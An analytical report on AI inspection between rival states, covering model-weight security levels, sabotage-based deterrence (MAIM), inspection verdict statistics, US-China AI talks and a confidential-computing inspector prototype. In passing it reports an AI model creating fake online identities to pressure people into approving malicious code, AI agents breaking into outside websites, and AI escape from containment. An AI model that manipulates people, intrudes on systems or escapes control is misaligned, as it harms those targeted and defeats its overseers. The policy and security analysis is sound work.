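# AI inspection between rival states: auditing the security of AI projects and reducing attacks on civilian data centres

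## Data centres, model weights and what an inspector would check

AI inspection is a proposed way for rival states to check each other's AI projects. An AI system, the *AI inspector*, would examine the code, logs, models or defences at a facility in one state and send a short answer to another. The checks matter because a government that cannot tell a dangerous AI project from an ordinary commercial service has some reason to sabotage both. Visits by human experts may not solve this problem, because people remember what they see, and AI developers have a lot they want to hide from rivals.

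The *inspected state* is the one whose facility the AI inspector examines, and the *inspecting state* is the one that wants the answer. (Technical papers often call them the "prover" and the "verifier".) The two states agree beforehand on a short list of possible answers, and the *verdict* is the one the inspecting state receives. *Leakage* is anything it learns beyond the verdict.

### A training run and its weak points

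An AI inspector would mostly examine the parts of a training run, the process that produces an AI model. A developer fills a data centre with specialised chips and supplies them with electricity and cooling. Code specifies the model's structure and the training procedure. As the chips process an enormous body of data, the program repeatedly adjusts a large set of numbers, called the *model weights*, to improve the model's outputs. After training, the weights contain what the model has learned, and anyone who copies them has the model.

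*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) counts any use of thousands of AI chips for several months as large-scale. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a study by the American research organisation RAND, cites a reported training cost of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or roughly 750 words of text. Someone who steals the weights therefore avoids nearly all of the expense.

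Theft also removes the developer's control over how a model is used. Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, a talk on the defence of AI data centres, pointed out that a thief can strip out the safety training that the developer added before release. The weights of a leading model fill terabytes, so a defender can watch for a transfer of that size. The methods behind a model are harder to protect. Thiergart noted that a valuable secret may be a couple of lines of code, and RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) adds that people can pick up some insights from a brief conversation or a look at a screen.

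An attacker might sabotage a model rather than steal it, by tampering with the training data or with the model itself, perhaps so gradually that the owner loses months of work before noticing. Thiergart expects sabotage to become more tempting once AI systems do much of AI research, because a laboratory delayed even briefly at that stage might never catch up. She admits that nobody knows how long a delay would have to be to be decisive. Anthropic (2026), the American developer of the Claude models, includes both theft and malicious modification of weights in its proposed legal definition of a critical safety incident.

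Insiders can misuse a model without stealing it. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how, in 2026, a few contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to obtain an access key and used Anthropic models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable. The route stayed open for several weeks. Nobody took weights or customer data, so an inspector who looked only for stolen weights would have missed the misuse.

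The model itself can also be a security threat. An AI agent is a model that carries out tasks in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line, and developers try to confine it to an environment with limited permissions. According to an August 2026 news article on the website of US congressman Ted Lieu's office, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found that the model Mythos had created fake online identities to pressure people into approving malicious code for an open-source project. An agent that behaved like this inside its developer's own network would already be past the defences meant to keep intruders out. Thiergart recommends treating such systems as a new type of insider threat, and thinks that containment can only delay an AI far more capable than people.

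The danger became more concrete in September 2026, when OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reported that the company's Astra model, given suitable tools and access, can find previously unknown security holes and work out how to exploit them against a wide range of well-defended targets, without a human directing the individual steps. SiliconANGLE had reported in August that OpenAI would run Astra in test environments with restricted network access and strengthen the encryption around its weights. These measures were meant to protect outside systems as well as the model itself.

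### RAND's five security levels

How secure model weights are depends on who is trying to steal them. RAND's 2024 study defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the strongest kind of attacker that a system can probably keep away from the weights. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts and compiled 38 methods of attack, from guessed passwords and bribed staff to armed break-ins. They scored how feasible each method was for five classes of attacker and assigned each defensive measure to the lowest level at which the attack it counters became realistic. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

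| Level | Attacker the system should withstand | Examples of added measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random | Multifactor authentication, access logs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attacks of moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, external security reviews |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, terrorist organisations, industrial spies and insiders | Copy-resistant software interface to the weights, two independent layers of security |
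| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups and intelligence agencies | Hardware limits on the rate of output, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a completely isolated network outside production use, eight independent layers |

The difference between SL4 and SL5 is how much priority a state gives the target. RAND describes SL4 attacks as operations that the top cyber powers can carry out more than 100 times a year, while SL5 covers their few highest-priority operations. In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 was not yet achievable and expected that developers would need help from national security agencies to reach it.

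The scale covers only the theft and copying of weights, so a laboratory could meet SL4 while training on poisoned data or letting an agent loose on the internet. The scale is also less certain at the higher levels, which deal with attacks by states. RAND's experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2. On defence against states, some thought the SL3 measures would stop everyone, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder a top-priority operation. RAND offers the levels as a rough guide and warns that judging which real systems meet them is difficult and even controversial. An inspector could confirm that the listed measures are in place, but experts disagree about whether they would keep out a foreign intelligence service.

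Estimates put AI developers at around SL3. In May 2025 Thiergart, who co-leads an industry task force on reaching SL5, estimated that most leading laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, that a few might have begun on SL4 measures, and that some were far behind. She stressed that this was her own estimate and that no laboratory states its level publicly. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay from mid-2026, estimates that developers' security is "broadly equivalent" to SL3, with some measures closer to SL4. One of these is Anthropic's control on how much data can leave its network, although the company enforces it in the network and RAND's SL4 calls for enforcement in hardware.

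The developers' own plans call for stronger security, but with conditions. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends security roughly in line with SL4 across the industry once AI can automate, or dramatically accelerate, the work of top research teams. Anthropic says it cannot commit to its industry-wide recommendations on its own, because a careful developer that stopped to meet them might lose ground to careless ones. OpenAI reported in August 2026 that it required its strictest safeguards for all work on Astra and that a significant number of projects remained paused until they met the new standard.

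Outsiders have little information to check any of this. Anthropic explains in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* that it redacted the public version partly to avoid telling attackers too much about its present defences. That is sensible, but it also leaves foreign governments unsure how good those defences are. If the SL3 estimates are right, though, a determined state could breach the security of most leading laboratories in 2026.

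### Why a rival's security matters

A state can steal from a rival's badly defended laboratories, but so can others. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, a post on the newsletter AI Lab Watch, argues for SL3 now because criminals could steal a model's weights and publish them, after which anyone could use them. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. A government that fears AI-assisted terrorism is therefore exposed to the least secure laboratory anywhere, including those in countries it regards as enemies.

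Baker and colleagues consider an AI system that, unless its makers developed it securely, would help terrorists obtain weapons of mass destruction or would escape control and cause damage worldwide on its own. If only one of two rival states takes care, it falls behind and the danger hardly shrinks. Both therefore have a motive to accept checks.

I would not lean on that motive too heavily — it has to compete with the wish to spy.

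A state that asks a rival to strengthen its security may also be the state best able to breach it. Its reasons for inspecting that security also depend on how the rival releases its models. Once a developer publishes a model's weights for anyone to download, as Thiergart suggested Chinese developers were doing with most of their models, nobody gains from guarding particular copies. The remaining reasons to inspect the developer's security would then be the risks of sabotage and loss of control.

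### Compliance checks and security audits

Inspectors can carry out a *compliance check*, to find out whether a facility is being used for something forbidden, or a *security audit*, to find out whether someone could rob or sabotage the facility, or whether an AI system could escape from it.

An inspector might check compliance with a limit on the number of arithmetic operations used to train one model, which Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) discuss in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*. The largest training runs of 2024 used about 10²⁵ operations. Suppose two states adopt that figure as the limit, and a data centre holds 10,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. Running continuously for 90 days, the chips perform about 3 × 10²⁵ operations, which is three times the limit if they were all used to train one model. If the chips were answering customers'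 questions instead, the operator broke no rule. An inspector cannot tell which happened by counting chips. Wasil and colleagues expect that inspectors would need chips that log their activity, and they also propose interviews with developers, audits of training records and possibly code reviews.

A security audit relies more on simulated theft. At SL3, RAND calls for an elite outside team that has access to the system's design and code and also tests what a disloyal employee could do. At SL4, it wants testers to try to copy the weights out of the system, both by hand and with automated tools. If the testers succeed, the facility has a weakness, whether or not its owner has broken any promise.

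A facility can pass either inspection and fail the other. A commercial laboratory might respect every limit on training but protect its weights poorly, while a forbidden military project might be very well guarded. If a treaty requires a certain level of security, poor defences also become a violation. Even then, the inspector needs records of what the chips did to check the limits on training, and has to try to break in to test security.

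The two inspections also carry different risks for the inspected state. A rival gains little from a verdict of "no forbidden training", but it can learn from a verdict of "weak security" that an attack may work, even if no details leak. The inspected state would want to repair the fault before the inspecting state hears of it, but that delay would also give it time to hide things.

The information an inspection reveals can be measured in bits. A verdict with *n* possible answers carries at most log₂ *n* bits, so a yes-or-no verdict carries at most one. One terabyte is eight trillion bits, so no series of short verdicts could reveal a model's weights. Small secrets are more exposed, because twenty yes-or-no verdicts can distinguish about a million possibilities, enough to identify a design choice if the inspecting state picks its questions cleverly. The two states therefore have to agree on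 the number of questions as well as their wording. A bit count also doesn't measure how valuable the information is, since a single bit that reveals a weak defence may be more useful to an attacker than pages of harmless records.

### Civilian compute and the view from above

*Civilian compute* means data centres and chips that serve commercial or public users and run no military work or destabilising AI project. The definition depends on how the hardware is used, because the same chips can train a chatbot, serve its customers or analyse military intelligence. An operator can switch between these uses by loading different software, so a data centre that was civilian when inspected may not be a week later.

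American export policy already faces this difficulty. Baker and colleagues observe that US controls on high-end AI chips, which cover more than a dozen countries, restrict harmless uses as well as the military ones they target. They suggest that reliable checks on how buyers use the chips could replace some of the sweeping bans. AI companies can also mix civilian and military work, so a company's name on a data centre is weak evidence that the work inside is civilian. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades AI developers on safety, reviewers flagged the industry's turn towards military uses as an emerging risk.

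Satellites can help inspectors find data centres. Wasil and colleagues note that commercial satellites can pick out details smaller than a metre, including specialised cooling units, and that infrared sensors can detect the chips' heat. Electricity use can give a rough estimate of how much computing a site performs. To conceal an undeclared data centre, an owner can put it underground or pump its heat into a large body of water. Baker and colleagues class satellite images as a supplement to stronger methods of verification. Even a perfect image of a declared site reveals little about what its chips are doing, because the building looks much the same from orbit whether they are answering schoolchildren's questions or training a military model.

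## The 2025 proposal to spare civilian data centres through AI inspections

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes having AI systems inspect a rival's data centres, though its main idea is deterrence by sabotage. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang co-founded Scale AI, a company that supplies training data. They asked how the United States and China might avoid a catastrophe over *superintelligence*, which they define as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. They expect a state that fears a rival's AI project to try to sabotage it. Inspections come fairly late in the plan, as a way for that state to find out which data centres it can leave alone.

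### Sabotage as a deterrent

The argument is that a state that built a superintelligence and kept control of it might gain a "strategic monopoly", enough power to dictate terms to everyone else. If it lost control, everyone would be in danger. Either outcome would threaten other states' survival, so Hendrycks and colleagues expect them to disable the project rather than wait.

The project they fear most is an *intelligence recursion*, in which AI systems do all the research needed to build better AI systems. They imagine an AI that does first-rate research at 100 times human speed, with 10,000 copies working around the clock. Even if this sped up progress only tenfold, a decade of AI development would fit into a year. They think a state attempting this at full speed would probably lose control of it.

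They call the resulting standoff *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction* (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Neither side can complete a bid for dominance, because the other would disable its AI project first.

The attacks escalate in stages. First, spies read a developer's internal messages and break into its employees' phones. Next comes covert sabotage, in which a state steals model weights, spoils a training run, or makes chips fail more often than they should. Training runs are unpredictable even without interference, so the victim may blame bad luck for the damage. A state that no longer minds being noticed can delete code or launch cyberattacks on a data centre or the power plant that feeds it. The next stage is "kinetic" attacks on the same targets, using missiles or bombs, though Hendrycks and colleagues think these are probably unnecessary. In the final stage, a state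 attacks many data centres at once or threatens things unrelated to AI.

Defence looks much harder than attack in this account. No one can currently protect an above-ground data centre from hypersonic missiles. A developer could bury one, but it would take three to five times as long to build and could cost several hundred billion dollars. Hackers and disloyal staff could still get in, and a rival could sabotage the site during construction. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that MAIM already describes the position of the AI superpowers.

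That conclusion is a bit too quick. The same paper advises states to agree on what each rung of the escalation ladder means, expand their ability to carry out cyberattacks, put data centres far from cities and promise not to fortify them. Because the standoff needs these measures to last, it is partly a policy the paper recommends, and states might choose a different one.

### Where inspections come in

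A state that threatens to attack dangerous AI projects needs to be able to identify them. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that the threat gives the state leverage to demand transparency from its rival, including inspections. The state then doesn't have to rely on espionage alone to decide whether an attack is justified, and is less likely to hit data centres that only run consumer AI services. They compare this to the Open Skies Treaty, under which unarmed aircraft flew over other members' territory to check that nobody was hiding missile deployments.

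Aircraft can't detect what a chip is computing, and human experts might pass on secrets they learned inside. The paper therefore suggests using an AI inspector to check compliance rather than audit security. It would analyse code and commands on site and issue a simple verdict, perhaps revealing only whether the facility is creating new destabilising models.

Hendrycks and colleagues call the idea "speculative but increasingly plausible" and give it one paragraph. They expect it to be useful in "the far future" too, when AI development may need fewer chips or be less centralised. The paragraph doesn't cover who would build the inspector or how each side would know that the other had not tampered with it.

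The proposal also leaves the word "destabilising" undefined, so inspectors would have no rule to apply. The paper distinguishes an intelligence recursion, which is fully autonomous, from the AI-assisted research that developers already do. The two differ in degree, so two governments would have to agree how much human involvement makes a project ordinary, and keep revising the answer as the technology changed. The paper does list "define escalation thresholds" and "adapt verification measures as AI evolves" among its *wicked* problems, meaning open-ended ones that no technical fix will settle.

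A more practical problem is that sparing consumer services works best if they run in separate buildings from the projects a rival fears, and the two may well share the same chips. If the inspector reports that a site is making a destabilising model, the consumer services there become a target along with the project. An attack on the power plant supplying the site would also affect anyone else who depends on it.

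### When a verdict prevents an attack, and when it causes one

Whether a verdict would spare anyone depends on what the inspecting state believed beforehand. An example with invented numbers shows how.

Suppose the inspecting state thinks a project is dangerous with probability *p*, and regards leaving a dangerous project alone as four times as bad as attacking a harmless one. It prefers to attack when 4*p* > 1 − *p*, or *p* > 0.2. The AI inspector gives a bad verdict on 90% of dangerous projects and 5% of harmless ones. A bad verdict on a harmless project is a *false alarm*.

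In the first case, *p* = 0.3, and the state attacks if there is no inspection. Out of 100 projects, 30 are dangerous and 70 are harmless. The inspector wrongly clears 3 dangerous projects and correctly clears 66.5 harmless ones, so the chance that a cleared project is dangerous is 3 in 69.5, or about 0.04. That is far below 0.2, so the state calls off an attack it would otherwise have made. Hendrycks and colleagues have this case in mind.

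Now take *p* = 0.1, where the state would not have attacked without an inspection. Out of 100 projects, 10 are dangerous and 90 are harmless. The inspector gives bad verdicts on 9 of the dangerous ones and 4.5 of the harmless ones, 13.5 in all. After a bad verdict, the chance that a project is dangerous is 9 in 13.5, or 0.67, and the state attacks. A third of those attacks hit harmless sites that would have been safe without inspections.

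| *p* before inspection | *p* after a clean verdict | *p* after a bad verdict | Harmless sites attacked per 100 sites, without inspection | Harmless sites attacked per 100 sites, with inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.67 | 0 | 4.5 |
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.89 | 70 | 3.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.30 | 0.99 | 20 | 20 |

With these error rates, inspection can cause attacks only when *p* is between about 0.01 and 0.2, and can prevent them only when *p* is between 0.2 and about 0.7. Above about 0.7 it changes nothing, because the state is suspicious enough to attack even after a clean verdict. The same inspector can therefore protect civilian data centres during a crisis, when suspicion is higher, but endanger them in calmer times.

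The example partly supports the claim about leverage. The owner of a harmless project that faces a rival with *p* = 0.3 should welcome the inspector, which cuts the chance of an attack from certainty to 5%. If the rival's *p* is 0.1, the inspector raises that chance from zero to 5%, so the owner should refuse. The threat of sabotage therefore secures access only when the other side takes it seriously, which gives the inspecting state a reason to exaggerate its suspicions. Refusing can also arouse suspicion, since a state with something to hide would refuse too.

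A second inspection would help a good deal. If *p* starts at 0.1, a bad first verdict raises it to 0.67, and a second inspection that finds nothing lowers it to about 0.17, just low enough to stop the attack. A state that waited for two bad verdicts would hit about 0.2 harmless sites per 100 instead of 4.5, and would still catch 8 of the 10 dangerous projects. But this only works if the two inspections make mistakes independently. Two copies of one AI model reading the same code would probably be fooled by the same things, so the second inspector ought to be a different system or look at different evidence.

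The inspecting state also has to trust the inspector, because it knows that a government with a secret project will prepare for the visit and might deceive the inspector. At *p* = 0.3, a clean verdict stops the attack only if the inspecting state believes that the inspector catches at least about 45% of dangerous projects, however many it actually catches.

A state may also attack a site without a bad verdict from an inspection. For example, it may be sure that exactly one of ten sites is dangerous but not know which, so *p* is 0.1 for each and it attacks none. It then inspects six sites and all get clean verdicts, which raises *p* for each of the other four to about 0.22. All four are now targets, although at least three of them are harmless. Inspecting some of a rival's data centres may therefore put the rest at greater risk than inspecting none.

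### Could an inspector see the danger?

The proposal assumes that inspectors can recognise a dangerous project. The 2025 AI Frontiers guest essay *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* questions whether rivals can observe the progress that matters. States mostly watch chips, computing power and data centres, but a better algorithm can matter just as much. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that cost much less to develop than leading American models, and senior US policymakers admitted they were surprised.

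Mistakes in either direction could be disastrous. In one of the essay's examples, the United States sees China stockpiling advanced chips, assumes it is racing to build superintelligence, and prepares to sabotage the effort, but China is only planning a nationwide cloud service. In another, American spies miss a powerful new model design and China reaches superintelligence first. Each government also knows that the other might panic. If Washington expects Beijing to attack as soon as it suspects an American breakthrough, Washington has a reason to attack first.

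Much of this criticism is about monitoring from outside, so it strengthens the case for inspections inside data centres. An AI inspector with access to the code and job records could tell a cloud service from a training run and notice a new training method that satellites would miss. But it may not be able to judge how much the new method matters. A valuable secret may be a couple of lines of code, as Thiergart remarked, and the inspector might read those lines and see nothing unusual in them.

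Two of the essay's other points are harder to answer. The first is that AI development is spread across many organisations, including at least a dozen laboratories working on advanced models in the United States, and an inspector can examine only the sites it knows about. The second is that progress may come in sudden jumps, which visits every few months would miss. The inspector would probably have to stay on site and report continuously, and each extra report would give the rival a little more information.

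The August 2025 essay adds that states shouldn't rely on inspection tools that don't exist yet and may come too late. A year later, in *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) pointed to recent work that measured and reduced leakage in six narrow verification tasks, but cautioned that this doesn't show the method would work across a whole inspection system facing a hostile state. The tools are closer to existing than they were in 2025, but they may still come too late.

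### The trade-off between transparency and security

Mark Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, builds on work by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who tried to explain why arms control is so rare. A state needs enough access to judge whether its adversary is keeping an agreement, but that access can also reveal the adversary's weaknesses, which the state could exploit in a later crisis or war. An agreement is possible only if some level of access would reassure one side and still be safe for the other, and often no such level exists.

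Some technologies make the gap worse. Daley cites a comparison by Vaynman and Tristan Volpe between missile silos and biotechnology. A silo is large, fixed and distinctive, so others can watch it from a distance. A fermenter may produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and the factory around it may contain many commercial secrets. AI data centres fall in between, because they are easy to spot but mix permitted and military work. To check whether a training run had stayed under a limit, an inspector might ask how many chips there are, how they are connected and what they were doing. The answers would also reveal how fast the state could mobilise its computing power and where the bottlenecks are.

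The AI inspector is meant to avoid this trade-off. If only the verdict gets out, the inspected state can allow very deep access without giving up much, and an agreement becomes easier to reach. This seems to be the best argument for the idea.

Daley replies that better monitoring can still mean better spying. An AI system that can detect a forbidden training run can also draw conclusions from small pieces of information. A series of routine compliance reports may show how often a laboratory starts new experiments, and any outages they mention show how reliable the country's chips are. A rival can combine all this with satellite images, electricity use and job advertisements, and store the data until it has a better model to analyse it. The inspected state must therefore consider what its rival could learn from today's reports in ten years' time, even though nobody knows the answer.

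He describes a feedback loop in which fear of spying leads a state to share less, so its rival becomes less certain that the state is complying. Opponents of the agreement in the rival state use this uncertainty to demand stricter checks, which require more access and increase the fear of spying. Better AI can speed up the loop from both directions, so a technically stronger monitor may leave less room for agreement.

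Much of the difficulty is political, because governments have to decide how much doubt to accept. In 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year under a nuclear test ban and the United States wanted seven, and neither figure came from a scientific calculation. Opponents of a complete ban also pointed out that a tester could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. This was possible, but how well it would work depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction, and each camp picked the assumptions that suited it. Daley expects the same over AI, with every imaginable way of cheating cited as proof that no check is good enough.

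Daley proposes a design rule he calls *filterability*. The answer to the compliance question should be separable from everything else the monitor sees, and the inspected state should be able to check for itself what the monitor collected, kept and passed on. Testers would measure how much information leaks over many repeated questions and in combination with other data. An AI inspector with a fixed list of verdicts partly meets this rule, but a rival could still combine the verdicts with what its spies learn elsewhere. Daley accepts that some leakage is unavoidable and hopes only to slow the loop.

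Daley and Hendrycks also disagree about why a leading state would let inspectors in. Daley thinks a modest bargain, in which both sides declare large training runs in advance and go on building, is plausible only if neither side expects a temporary lead to become permanent. If a lead could be decisive, the leading state would lose its advantage by giving warning and would have no reason to take part. Hendrycks and colleagues assume that a lead could be decisive and rely on the threat of sabotage to make the leader negotiate. Their case for inspection therefore depends on the strength of that threat. If the leader thinks that it can withstand an attack, or that its rival won't dare to launch one, it will keep inspectors out.

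### Vulnerable on purpose

MAIM works only while AI projects are easy to damage. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this to the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences so that each stayed exposed to the other's retaliation. They want similar understandings that nobody will build fortified data centres, since even a rumour of one could alarm a rival.

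A facility that nobody can rob or sabotage would do best in a security audit, but under MAIM it would also alarm rival states the most. A frightened state might therefore prefer an audit to find that its rival's security was poor.

Taken as a whole, the 2025 strategy seems to call for strong protection of model weights against terrorists and other "rogue actors", while leaving superpowers able to disable each other's projects. On RAND's scale that would mean something like SL3, but not as high as SL5. An audit could aim for that middle range, but RAND's experts disagree, so nobody could promise that a given set of defences would stop a crime syndicate and still let in a foreign intelligence service. Others could also find the flaws that such a service uses.

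Stronger cybersecurity blocks the lower rungs of the ladder, where a state quietly spoils a training run, but it does nothing against a missile. A state that had lost its quiet options might give up, or it might turn to violent ones. Stronger cybersecurity could therefore increase the danger to the civilian data centres that inspections were supposed to spare.

Still, good security removes some of the reasons for attacking. A security audit that finds a laboratory well guarded could reassure a rival that fears stolen weights or an escaped AI, and the rival's estimate of *p* should fall. Good security does not reassure a rival that fears domination by a successful, well-controlled project, and might even make that fear worse. Reassuring that rival would require a compliance check.

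Hendrycks and colleagues also mention a "joint off-switch", a way for several states to stop a project together. This would let a developer improve its defences without escaping deterrence. But the switch itself would be a very attractive target, and both sides would have to believe it would work when needed.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The two governments have started talks on AI, but about much more modest measures than inspections. They held a first dialogue in September 2026 during a round of trade talks in the United States, as a Chinese commerce ministry spokesman confirmed in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington later that month, they agreed to continue the dialogue and to open a communication channel for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both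 official texts, which are nearly identical except that the White House uses Donald Trump's preferred term for AI, "super intelligence". In both, the governments promise to "exchange views" on risks and benefits, but neither passage commits them to open data centres to inspectors.

The incident channel addresses a problem similar to the one MAIM raises. OpenAI had acknowledged that its AI agents broke into outside websites, including an Australian government data portal. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche asks how, after a similar break-in between the US and China, one government would convince the other that it was not a deliberate attack. A hotline lets a government give that assurance quickly, but it can't show that the assurance is true. An AI inspector with access to the agents' logs might be able to show this. Stephen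 Wu, an investor quoted in the same article, says much depends on whether the agreement defines an "incident" and on who answers the call.

The next exchange was due in November. On 10 November the US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, described the contacts so far as technical-level conversations with nothing to announce, according to IANS's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio*. The treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two sides to compare their methods of testing advanced models before release. This is the closest either government has publicly come to discussing inspection, but it falls some way short because each side would be testing its own models.

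Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed no major military operation should begin without a human being involved (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). It would be natural to verify this promise, but very hard. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

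The summit was separate from the dialogue between officials. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese newspaper report, said the dialogue's next round was confirmed for the 27th, and on 24 November Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described it as upcoming. It is unclear whether the round took place. The reported plans for it do not mention inspecting data centres.

Specialists don't expect the proposal to be taken up soon. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, told The Straits Times that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". In China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), James Lewis, who has taken part in negotiations with China, rejected arms control as a framework for now, partly because negotiators lack the data they would need. According to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*, Trump told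 the Shenzhen gathering of Asia-Pacific leaders that the United States opposes any "globalist" regulation of AI, which is a bad sign for an international inspectorate.

Neither Chinese nor US law yet guarantees a country's own independent evaluators the access that AI inspectors from a rival government would need. The analyst Poe Zhao told The Indian Express that Chinese regulators can examine training data and algorithms, but that the rules give independent outsiders no continuing role inside a laboratory as it develops a model. In the United States, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed giving outside evaluators that kind of access, but Zhao notes that this is not current regulation.

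## Agentic Witnessing: an AI inspector limited to four answers

The 2025 proposal left open how an AI inspector would work. *Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026) describes a design in detail and reports tests of a prototype. Antony Rowstron, who works at ARIA, a British government research agency, had company audits and scientific publishing in mind rather than treaties. But the problem is similar, because one side wants to know something about files that the other won't show.

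Cryptographers can solve part of this with zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing anything else. But the statement has to be mathematically exact, and "this code implements the method in that document" is not. Rowstron instead has a language model read the files and give a judgement, which is weaker than a proof.

### From question to signed answer

The inspecting side writes the questions and the inspected side keeps the files. The AI inspector runs between them in a *trusted execution environment*, a sealed part of a processor that hides the data from the machine's owner. (Running code in this way is called *confidential computing*.)

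The inspected side first signs a ticket that sets the limits, for example 40 questions and 50 requests for files per question. It then starts the inspector, and the processor signs a statement of which code it has loaded. The inspector's code is public, so both sides can check that nobody has altered it.

Next, the inspected side commits to the contents of its files. It runs each file through a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short code that changes if anyone edits the file. It then hashes the whole list of codes and signs the result. This *cryptographic commitment* reveals nothing useful about the files but makes any later change to them detectable.

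The inspecting side begins with a broad question, such as whether the code does what a document claims. Its own language model splits this into narrower questions and picks each one after receiving the previous answer. To answer, the inspector can list the files, search them or read one. It hashes every file it receives and stops the inspection if the code doesn't match the commitment.

Each request and reply also goes into a running record. If *H*ᵢ₋₁ is the record so far, the next entry is

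*H*ᵢ = hash(*H*ᵢ₋₁, requestᵢ, replyᵢ).

The first entry, *H*₀, contains the file commitment and the ticket. Every entry depends on all the earlier ones, so nobody can remove or swap a file without changing the final code. The inspected side signs this code together with the answer, and the inspector signs the result, which ties the answer to the files it is based on.

The answer can only be True, False, Unsure or Error. A fixed filter, which is ordinary code and not a language model, blocks everything else, so even if a question tricks the inspector into quoting a file, the quotation doesn't get out. Free-text answers would be risky even without tricks, because AI agents can expose sensitive data when a user's request is harmless. Baek, Noh and colleagues (2026), at the South Korean and Singaporean AI safety institutes, tested agents for this risk on 12 realistic tasks in which nobody was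 attacking them.

Rowstron checked the exchange of messages with two formal verification tools, which found no way to forge an answer or to extract the files from the messages. Those checks treat the language model as a black box, so they don't show that its answers are right.

### Twenty-one codebases

Rowstron tested the design on 21 published computer science papers whose code was public, treating the code as secret. The inspecting side had the paper and five broad questions. He then repeated the test, pairing each codebase with a wrong paper picked at random from the other 20, so the correct answer to the first two questions should always be no.

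| Question | Right paper | Wrong paper | Answers that changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the code implement the paper? | 18 yes, 2 partly, 1 no | 21 no | 21 expected to be no |
| Is there good evidence that the results came from this code? | 19 yes, 2 no | 21 no | 21 expected to be no |
| Is the code complete and tested? | 17 yes, 4 no | 15 yes, 6 no | 6 |
| Is it of production or prototype quality? | 5 production, 16 prototype | 7 production, 14 prototype | 4 |
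| Is the cryptography correct? | 5 yes, 14 no, 2 not applicable | 7 yes, 9 no, 5 not applicable | 8 |

The inspector did well on the first two questions. It rejected every wrong paper. Rowstron checked its five unexpected answers for the right papers and thought they were correct. One project lacked the operating system changes its paper described, and another was little more than a skeleton. But a randomly chosen wrong paper is easy to reject, and none of the 21 teams had tried to deceive an inspector.

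The other three questions are about the code alone, so their answers should have stayed the same when the paper changed, but 18 of the 63 (29%) changed. (Rowstron reports under 20%, which is correct only as a share of all 105 answers.) He found that the changed answers were mostly borderline cases. That is a problem for treaties, because "is this project destabilising?" is a much vaguer question than whether some code is complete.

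As a further check, Rowstron gave a coding tool, Gemini CLI, full access to the code. It agreed with every answer to the first two questions and disputed 11 of the other 63, though in three of those it disputed only the reasoning. In four cases it contradicted the inspector's reports of problems with cryptography, and in three of those it found no cryptography in the code. Gemini CLI and the inspector both used Google's Gemini models and might share blind spots, which weakens the comparison.

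The inspector keeps no memory between questions, so that nobody can influence later answers through earlier ones. This security feature led to one mistake, in which the inspector correctly reported that the skeleton project did not implement its paper, but then, with no memory of that answer, judged the same code to be complete.

An inspection took 56 minutes on average, ranging from 20 to 85, and needed 38 narrow questions and about 606 file requests. The language model accounted for at least 96% of the time. Rowstron measured time and requests but not financial cost. None of the codebases was larger than 26 megabytes, whereas an inspector at a data centre might have to search months of logs.

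The tests also did not use the hardware meant to keep the files secret. Rowstron's processor had no sealed environment, so he simulated one, and the inspector sent what it read to Google's Gemini 3 Pro over the internet. A company that already trusts Google with its code might accept this, but China would not for a laboratory's secrets. The design allows a small model to run entirely inside the sealed environment, but Rowstron did not test that version and expects it to perform worse.

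He also had the system inspect its own code. Early on, the inspector found that the software did not yet include the paper's main defence against leakage, a limit on the number of questions. It later rated the project's attempts to extract secrets from the system as low quality.

### What a thousand questions can reveal

The limit on questions matters because even answers chosen from only four options can together reveal a secret. Each answer carries at most log₂ 4 = 2 bits, so *K* questions can leak at most 2*K* bits. The 40 questions Rowstron suggests could therefore leak at most 80 bits.

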